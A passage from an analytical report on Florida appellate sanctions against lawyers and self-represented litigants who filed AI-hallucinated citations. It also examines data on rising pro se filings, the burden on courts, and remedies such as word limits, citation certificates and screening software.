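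Both men owned up only after the judges had caught them. Nobody in the table corrected an error unprompted, probably because such cases seldom lead to a published ruling. The clearest judicial statement about early candour comes from a federal appeals court in San Francisco. ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that in June 2026 the court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" had the lawyers disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief.

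### Lawyers who defended themselves

The brief in *Russell v. Mells* cited only three cases, all incorrectly. One case did not exist, and the lawyer attributed words to the other two that came from elsewhere. She told the court that "computer generated searches" had produced the citations and that she had not checked them properly. She blamed the misquotations mainly on misplaced quotation marks and said Florida law supported the substance of her argument.

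In *Lucas*, the judges agreed with the lawyer about the law and accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone. But they found it "simply unacceptable" to imply that the errors hardly mattered because the argument was sound. Her list of errors is the shortest in the table, but it led to the same referral as the much longer list in *Rangel*.

Her opponent, who had no lawyer, won the appeal. Lucas called the opponent's original complaint "rambling" but held that the trial judge should have let her try again, since her latest version was fairly concise. The judges treated the rambling as a fault she could correct and did not suggest that it was misconduct or that AI was involved.

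The lawyer in *Doc App* was far more combative. When the judge could not find a case he had cited, he replied that it existed and he had only given the wrong reference. She looked up the case he now offered and found that it did not support his argument either, so he had misrepresented it twice. The lawyer said there was "no misconduct to explain or address" and asked her to sanction the other side. She called his answer "as colossal a collection of excuses and projection" as she had seen in 25 years as a judge.

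Like Soroka in her 82-page response, he did not tell the judge whether he had used AI, and the judge held his silence against him. But he had told the opposing lawyer by email that he used AI only to help with drafting and organisation, and that he compared every quotation "word-for-word" with the official text. His motion was full of misquotations, so the judge didn't believe him. Soroka gave a similar assurance, but she has admitted only one misquotation, which undermines it much less.

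After the judge sanctioned him, he changed his tone and asked her to reconsider. He accepted that the errors were serious and his alone, described the new checks he had introduced, and agreed that he should pay the other side's reasonable costs. According to Law360's *Florida Atty Says Sanctions For Fake Citations Go Too Far*, he also argued that the judge had relied heavily on matters her order to show cause had not raised, including his supposed use of AI.

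That is a fair point in principle, because a lawyer can't answer a charge that nobody has made. Soroka could make the same argument about her claim that the trial judge mocked her name, if the September order did not mention that claim. The argument would help her less, though, because a referral decides nothing by itself and she can answer the Bar if it investigates.

### The closest match: *Eclectic Synergy*

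*Eclectic Synergy, LLC v. Mona Seredin and The Estate of Alexander Seredin* (2026) resembles Soroka's case in procedure. A company asked the trial judge to disqualify the other side's lawyer, and the judge refused. The company's lawyer then asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to step in before the case was over. The appellate judges thought his petition looked AI-generated and ordered him to explain it. After he answered, they rejected his main argument as meritless, and Arnold reports that they referred him to the Bar.

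But he was trying to disqualify a lawyer, not a judge. Florida courts are sceptical of such motions because they interfere with the client's choice of lawyer and are often tactical. On a first motion to disqualify a judge, by contrast, the judge must accept the sworn facts as true. Soroka's motion therefore failed under a test that is, in this respect, much more favourable to the person filing it.

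The lawyer in *Eclectic Synergy* cited a 2008 Fourth District decision that the court had never issued, and the reference led to an unrelated case. He said he had been researching the law of several states and had accidentally put the Florida court's name on an Ohio decision. The judges looked up the Ohio decision and found that it concerned an arbitration award and was irrelevant to his petition. A later Ohio ruling had also overruled it, which he had not told them. They did not find his explanation credible.

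Soroka's explanation for her misquotation is less specific than his, at least as Colliander reports it. That makes it harder to disprove, but it also gives the Bar less reason to accept it. If she can show where the words came from, she will be in a much better position than he was.

He did not acknowledge using AI and said he had relied on a paralegal for research. A nonexistent case was central to the judges' complaint, but he had also labelled one request an emergency although nothing in the case needed attention within hours, and the judges called the label frivolous. So by May the Fourth District was already criticising a petition that looked AI-made for wasting its time in ways other than false citations.

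### Forty-six hallucinations, but few invented cases

In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, Rothstein-Youakim (2026) counted 31 hallucinations in the lawyer's amended opening brief and 15 in his reply. This is the ruling that Law360 reported in August as involving at least 46.

The number includes real cases, because the judges also count a case as a hallucination if the lawyer cites it for something that isn't in it. All 31 errors in the amended brief were either miscitations of this kind or false quotations from real cases. Rothstein-Youakim names only one wholly fake case, in the reply. By the same count, the brief in *Rangel* had about twenty errors, so the two cases are closer than the headline suggests.

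The lawyer's conduct afterwards was much worse than in *Rangel*. U.S. Bank's answer had pointed out that some of his cases did not say what he claimed, and he then filed a reply containing the other 15 errors. In January 2026 the judges gave him a list of all 46 errors and four days to produce the cases with the relevant passages marked. He ignored the judges for over a month. They then struck his briefs and had their clerk write to his clients in case he had not told them.

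He responded three days later that he had no specific explanation for missing the order, and mentioned preparing for a trip to Japan. He also said he had not fully understood that AI can invent citations. Rothstein-Youakim noted that he claimed to accept full responsibility but never apologised for the time he had wasted.

The judges fined him $500 for the late response and $1,000 for misusing AI. They also ordered him to pay U.S. Bank for the work of answering his amended brief. The trial court still had to set that amount, which could easily exceed the fines. The judges wrote that they would have sanctioned him even if he had been apologetic, and cited *Rangel*, where the lawyer was remorseful, as precedent.

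The ruling could also affect how Soroka's false quotation is judged. The Florida Supreme Court's rule that lawyers promise their citations are accurate dates only from June 2026, but Rothstein-Youakim held that it made explicit what a lawyer's signature already meant. On that view, it matters less whether Soroka filed the quotation before or after the change.

### People who represented themselves

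The Fourth District decided *Avery* on the same day as *Eclectic Synergy*. Both cases involved false citations. The court referred the lawyer in one to the Bar and prohibited the self-represented man in the other from filing on his own. According to Perez, the judges will accept further filings from him only if a member of the Bar signs them. Rumberger adds that he risked losing his pending cases unless a lawyer took them on. The judges rejected the argument that the Americans with Disabilities Act, a federal anti-discrimination law, entitled him to use AI.

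Such a ban would have no effect on Soroka, because she is a member of the Bar and could sign her own filings. The Bar can't discipline someone who isn't a lawyer, so the two penalties are hard to rank. A ban takes effect immediately and can end the case of someone who can't afford a lawyer, whereas a lawyer can keep practising after a referral and may never face charges. In the short term, the man in *Avery* was probably worse off than the lawyer in *Eclectic Synergy*.

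Jones had already lost his law licence, so the court treated him like any other self-represented litigant. The total Hill reports averages nearly four filings a month.

Florida judges often warn self-represented people before going that far. Rothstein-Youakim lists ten Florida appellate rulings on AI hallucinations from 2024 to May 2026. At least five involve people without lawyers. The courts sanctioned two of them, warned two and ordered one to explain herself. In the three rulings that involve lawyers, the courts referred two and ordered the third to explain herself.

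Federal judges in Florida have shown similar patience. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, describes a self-represented plaintiff who admitted in 2025 that the only case cited in his motion was an AI hallucination. The judge denied the motion but gave him only a "final warning".

A party can win despite citing invented cases. In *Shiloh Friend v. Carlos Serpa, Jr* (2025), where neither party had a lawyer, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal complained of "phantom authority" in the winning side's papers. The judges left the original decision in place and dealt with the false citations separately.

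### What goes with a heavier penalty?

One invented case has been enough for a referral, so the number of errors doesn't seem to decide whether judges refer a lawyer to the Bar. It may affect other penalties. The lawyer with 46 errors paid the only fine in the table, but a third of it was for ignoring a court order.

Repetition seems to matter more, particularly for people without lawyers. Jones had filed dozens of documents, and the man in *Avery* had at least two cases before the court. Judges also blamed lawyers for continuing after the other side had warned them. The *Rangel* judges penalized the lawyer partly because he had not read his opponent's reply or corrected his brief afterwards.

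The lawyers in *Rangel* and *JMOR Properties* were candid but still received referrals. They avoided fines and fee awards, but so did the lawyers in *Russell v. Mells* and *Eclectic Synergy*, who had made excuses. The two lawyers who paid more had done worse than make excuses, as one accused his opponent and the other did not answer at all.

Fee awards also depend on whether the other side had any fees to recover. Nobody appeared for the other side in *Eclectic Synergy* or *JMOR Properties*, and the opponent in *Russell v. Mells* had no lawyer. *Rangel* is the only one of these cases in which opposing lawyers had plainly done extra work and the judges did not make the offending lawyer pay for it. That lawyer was also the most apologetic, which is slight evidence, from a single case, that apologizing helps a lawyer avoid paying the other side's fees.

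Rothstein-Youakim gives examples from other states in which judges reduced a fine because the lawyer was candid. But the size of the fine may depend more on which court hears the case than on how well the lawyer apologises. A federal judge in New York thought $1,000 was right for a candid lawyer, while the California court that imposed a $10,000 fine called it "conservative" partly because the lawyer was remorseful.

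The type of penalty depends largely on whether the filer is a lawyer. Lawyers also find it harder to avoid a penalty. In *Capital Standard*, the clients could replace their briefs, but the lawyer still faced sanctions. In *Kings Roofing NWFL, LLC v. Fusion Works Construction, LLC*, the parties agreed in April 2026 to drop the appeal. The judges dismissed it but kept the power to sanction a lawyer who appeared to have cited fabricated cases.

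Eight rulings are too few to separate these influences, especially since the worst kinds of misconduct tend to occur together. The table includes only the six lawyers whom judges referred, so it can't show how often judges choose a milder response, as a federal judge in Florida did in September 2026. The judge called a cannabis company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst". Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* reports that the judge denied the motion and warned the company's in-house lawyer against further chatbot misuse.

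Judges can also give a warning in a short, unreported order or let a bad citation pass without comment. Other cases were still open when the courts published their rulings. In *Rodriguez v. Rodriguez* (2026), the Sixth District asked a lawyer to explain why it should not sanction her or refer her to the Bar. If several of these cases end without a referral, the pattern in the table will look weaker.

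Since August 2025, Florida's appellate judges have been willing to refer a lawyer to the Florida Bar over a single invented case, even when they accepted that the lawyer meant no harm. Soroka's referral is therefore weak evidence that she behaved unusually badly.

### What was new in September 2026?

In all six earlier referrals, the judges could point to cited authority that did not exist. The September panel instead criticised Soroka's filings as frivolous, unfocused and hard to understand. It also threatened a lawyer with sanctions over writing that it thought looked AI-made, which none of the six earlier rulings did.

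The July 2026 ruling on "nonsense" arguments is the closest comparison. Mealey's reports that the woman had sued a lawyer over a failed property sale and was appealing an order to pay more than $65,000 in fees and costs. The judges treated her brief as an example of a "growing problem" with AI-generated briefs from people without lawyers. Mealey's mentions no invented cases, but its summary is too short to rule them out. In September the judges made a similar complaint about a lawyer.

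A lawyer will find a complaint about unclear writing harder to answer than one about citations. In *Rangel* and *Capital Standard*, the judges told the lawyers to produce the cases and mark the passages they relied on. A lawyer can answer such an order honestly by complying or by admitting that the passages don't exist. Soroka could not prove that her petition was clear by highlighting a passage. She could have conceded that it was too long and badly organised, but if she did not use AI, she had nothing to confess about AI use, the point that attracted most attention.

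She had admitted the false quotation by October, so the judges never had to decide whether to refer a lawyer to the Bar for unfocused writing and weak arguments alone.

The Fourth District returned to the September theme when it barred Jones from filing. "Abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice," the judges wrote. The phrase "abusive AI filing" also appears in Soroka's case. Hill's report does not mention invented cases there either, but describes a complaint that Jones had flooded the trial court with documents.

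## Do AI-written filings burden the courts, and what reduces the burden?

In the September opinion that Wilkins quotes, the panel wrote that abusive AI filing "clogs dockets". Data from US federal courts partly support this claim. People without lawyers file far more lawsuits than they did before ChatGPT, and each lawsuit produces more paperwork, but the cases don't take longer to finish. The main studies count cases and documents, not pages, so they can't show whether filings have grown longer, which was one of the panel's main complaints about Soroka. They also provide little evidence about lawyers or Florida's appellate courts. Soroka denies using AI to generate filings, so her case isn't evidence for or against the panel's claim.

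### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most quoted count of court decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other hallucinated material. His database listed 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, it had listed 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

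New cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the total grew by about 1,620 over roughly the same period, so he probably found more than 200 older decisions late. If so, the counts for recent quarters will rise too. The latest figure also covers little more than half a quarter. A ruling can come long after the filing it concerns. In *Capital Standard*, the judges listed the lawyer's errors in January and ruled in August.

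It is also unclear whether the models people use for free have improved. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 got worse again, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. OpenAI has released newer models since, so these results don't rule out Charlotin's explanation for 2026.

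A case enters the database only if someone notices the false material, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The true number of filings with invented citations must be higher, though some entries rest on inference. Charlotin records the AI tool in one British tribunal case from November 2025 only as "implied". Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

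Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He is right relative to the courts' total work, since American federal trial courts alone receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. But his count is a poor measure of slop, because it excludes rambling petitions that cite only real cases. Judges could receive more padding than ever even if invented citations disappeared.

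### Are people filing more lawsuits?

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the main study of filing volume, covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation over a single product. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share began to climb about a year after ChatGPT's release.

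| Federal fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Cases with a self-represented litigant | Share of cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The growth seems to have continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 such suits "so far in 2026 (as of May)". If that count starts with the fiscal year in October 2025, the annual rate was roughly 44,000 to 50,000.

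Almost all of the increase comes from self-represented plaintiffs, who filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. The number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. The increase is concentrated in cases where the hardest part of filing is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Shah and Levy found almost no increase in fields like patents and securities fraud, where a plaintiff needs expertise for much longer.

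### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no courts without it for comparison. To look for AI writing, they ran 200 complaints from each year through Pangram, the commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and underrepresents those from people without lawyers.

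*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots, with everyone else. Across 89 federal districts, the share of cases involving self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 points more after an adjustment for earlier trends. The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected both groups in the same district, such as a change in filing fees. About nine in ten prisoners' cases already involved self-representation, so their share had little room to rise, but the result holds on a statistical scale that allows for this. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

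Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Federal agencies have also cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which leaves people to sue for themselves. The consumer protection bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025.

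The debt argument fits the data poorly, because people sued by their creditors are defendants, while the increase is among plaintiffs. The enforcement argument is stronger, because the largest jump came in 2025 and the comparison with prisoners doesn't rule out a cause that mainly affects people outside prison.

Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small claims courts, where a chatbot saves people little work because lawyers can't appear and the claim is a one-page form. General financial distress would probably have pushed up small claims too, so AI likely explains a good part of the federal increase, but none of these studies can measure how much.

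State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, but there is less evidence from them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports a study of complaints from four county-level state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, hardly any complaints looked AI-assisted in 2022, but by 2026 over a third of those the researchers examined did. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives the same figure for San Francisco and notes that the figure excludes debt-collection cases.

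The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings in which a judge had already identified false citations, taken from Charlotin's database. Calibration was necessary because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted complaints would not measure the burden on courts, since a clear, short complaint written with a chatbot may save a judge time.

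### Are the courts falling behind?

Shah and Levy measured activity inside cases by counting docket entries, such as motions, responses, orders and hearing notices. In the 54 federal trial courts with full data, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days by the second quarter of 2025 than the average before AI. Most of the increase came from having more cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3.

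Lawyers are filing more too. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Courts that regulated only self-represented litigants would not address this increase.

Cases are not taking longer so far, as they would if dockets were clogged in the ordinary sense. Roughly the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days in 2023–2025 as in 2015–2019. Judges and their staff may be working harder or giving each case less attention, but the data don't show which.

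Docket entries also don't measure length. A two-line notice and an 80-page motion each count as one entry, and some entries are the judge's own orders. The main evidence on length is what judges say. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that judges and legal experts are worried about the number, length and complexity of AI-generated filings from people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues quote a federal judge in Indiana who called checking false citations an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

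Judges know best how long a bad filing takes to deal with, so their accounts are good evidence that some filings waste hours, but not of how common those filings are. A judge with a manageable caseload has no reason to write about it. The evidence for the Fourth District is the panel's warning and a few striking cases, such as that of the disbarred lawyer with more than 70 filings. This is enough to show a problem in particular cases, but not that AI has slowed the court as a whole.

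AI-written filings also cost the other side money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. An employer usually has to pay a lawyer to answer even a hopeless suit.

### Five minutes to write, ten hours to read

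A chatbot can write a filing far faster than a judge can read it. The following example is hypothetical and does not describe Soroka's 82-page response, which nobody has shown to be written by AI.

An 80-page filing with 300 words on each page has 24,000 words, or about 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that chatbots generate. At 100 tokens a second, a chatbot writes it in a little over five minutes. A judge who spends two and a half minutes on each page needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to read it. A panel of three needs 10 hours in total, more than 100 times as long as the chatbot took.

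That reading speed of 120 words a minute is slow because judges have to compare what they read with the record. At 250 words a minute, the panel would need just under five hours. Judges can also stop early if a motion is obviously late, and their law clerks may do the first reading. The opposing lawyer has less freedom to skip pages. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, 3 hours and 20 minutes of reading would cost the client about $1,330, not including the time to write a reply.

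The imbalance shrinks a great deal if the filer reads the document before submitting it. Reading at the judge's speed adds 3 hours and 20 minutes to the five minutes of generation, so the panel spends about three times as long on the document as the filer does, instead of 100 times. Florida already requires anyone who signs a filing to have read it. People who obey that rule can't file AI-written documents much faster than they can read them.

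### Bad filings before AI, and good ones since

Courts received long, hopeless filings well before chatbots existed. According to a study that ABA Journal cites, self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

Results for self-represented litigants have changed little since AI arrived. Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. The results should have become clearly worse if chatbots were mainly attracting worthless claims, so the extra work seems to come mostly from a larger number of similar cases.

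Cohen-Sasson found that, among finished cases, judges had dismissed 61.1% of the complaints his stylistic test flagged as AI-like and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints also contained more legal citations, which made them look better supported. Their win rate was slightly lower, but there were too few judgments for that difference to mean much.

These findings are compatible. Flagged complaints made up only about a sixth of the finished cases in that comparison, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point. A style-based test may also pick out people who copied a chatbot's draft with few changes, and they may have taken the least care.

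The best argument for tolerating some extra paperwork is that many people with good claims never get to court. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, writes that most individuals' legal claims go unpursued because of barriers to litigation. He expects AI to lower those barriers but also to strain the courts with extra claims, which would give people more access to justice but might reduce its quality.

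Some people seem to benefit. In Shah and Levy's figures, settlements in self-represented cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The data don't include what the plaintiffs received, and some of them might have sued anyway with a lawyer.

It is less clear that the poorest people benefit most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% before AI to 35.9% afterwards, according to Cohen-Sasson. But many people can pay the $405 federal filing fee and still can't afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law objects to describing such people as a burden when they are using the only help they can afford.

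This argument is much weaker for lawyers. Their clients already have access to the courts, and a client who pays for a petition gains nothing if the judges can't follow it. Courts can reasonably be stricter with lawyers than with people who have no one else to write for them.

Penalties might also frighten people away from legitimate uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot to explain a form, but no study cited here measures that. Self-represented federal filings were apparently still rising in 2026, so there is no sign that people are generally being deterred from filing, though those figures exclude anyone who decided not to sue. There is also little evidence that penalties prevent abuse. The Indiana judge wrote in February 2025 that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct".

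### Which remedy for which problem?

Most of the proposed remedies target false citations or repeat filers. Only word and page limits deal directly with length.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it misses | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or page limits | Length of a single document | Large numbers of short documents | None measured |
| AI disclosure | Which documents staff should check | Length, relevance and clarity | None measured |
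| Citation certificates | Invented or inaccurate authorities | Padding and weak arguments | Too new in Florida to judge |
| Cost awards | The other side's expense | The court's own time, and filers who can't pay | None measured |
| Filing bans | People who file again and again | First-time filers | They stop one person; no figures for a court's workload |
| Screening software | Invented citations and misquotations | Relevance and clarity | Good test results, no measured saving of time |

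A word limit comes closest to addressing the September complaint. If the hypothetical filing were limited to the 13,000 words Florida allows for an opening brief, the panel's reading time would fall from 10 hours to about five and a half. A clerk can enforce the limit with a word count, without deciding whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. A lawyer with a long history of incidents to describe could ask for more space and explain why. But a 13,000-word filing can still be all padding, and a limit on each document doesn't stop someone from filing dozens of them.

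Disclosure is meant to tell court staff which filings need closer checking. But it depends on the honesty of the people the court has most reason to worry about, and careful users have to comply too. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, expects labels to become useless because AI will be part of almost all legal software and lawyers will end up labelling everything. Florida ended its local disclosure orders in June 2026, after only about four months in Broward County, so there was little time to learn whether they helped.

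Florida chose a citation certificate instead, as LaGrone reported in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (2026). The certificate takes little effort, and it may prompt some people to look up their cases before signing. Free tools, including several from the nonprofit Free Law Project that Hicks describes, make that easier for people who can't pay for a legal database. Charlotin's counts were already falling before the certificate took effect, so it will be hard to tell from them whether it works.

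Cost awards move the expense of a bad filing onto the person responsible. Daily Journal's *A flood at the courthouse door* suggests extending a federal rule under which a party who rejects a settlement offer and then does worse in court pays the other side's later costs. That would discourage weak claims, but a lawyer with a strong claim could still file 80 unreadable pages. The rule would also frighten a person with modest savings much more than a large company. The article also proposes more money for judges, clerks and courtrooms. This avoids that problem and would help with extra cases whatever their cause, though the public would pay for it.

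Filing bans suit people like the disbarred lawyer, but they can't do much about the overall increase, because a court can't ban someone for repeated abuse on their first filing. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in it before. Shah and Levy also tentatively concluded from plaintiffs' surnames that existing filers are suing somewhat more often, but that new filers account for most of the growth.

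Screening software has the best test results. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts, mostly from federal appeal briefs that predate widespread AI use, and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web. It caught every nonexistent case, 97.1% of the references that led to a different case, 84.0% of the misrepresented cases and 82.6% of the misquotations. It caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

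A tool like that would have had a good chance of catching errors like the false quotation Soroka admitted, before or after she filed it. These percentages don't show how often the software raises false alarms, which a clerk would have to spend time checking. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Courts have begun to try related tools. Stanford researchers and Los Angeles County have introduced software that checks for defects in default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond. Liu and colleagues did not test whether citation screening saves courts time, and their software does not look for irrelevant or unintelligible passages, so a clerk or judge would still have to read those.
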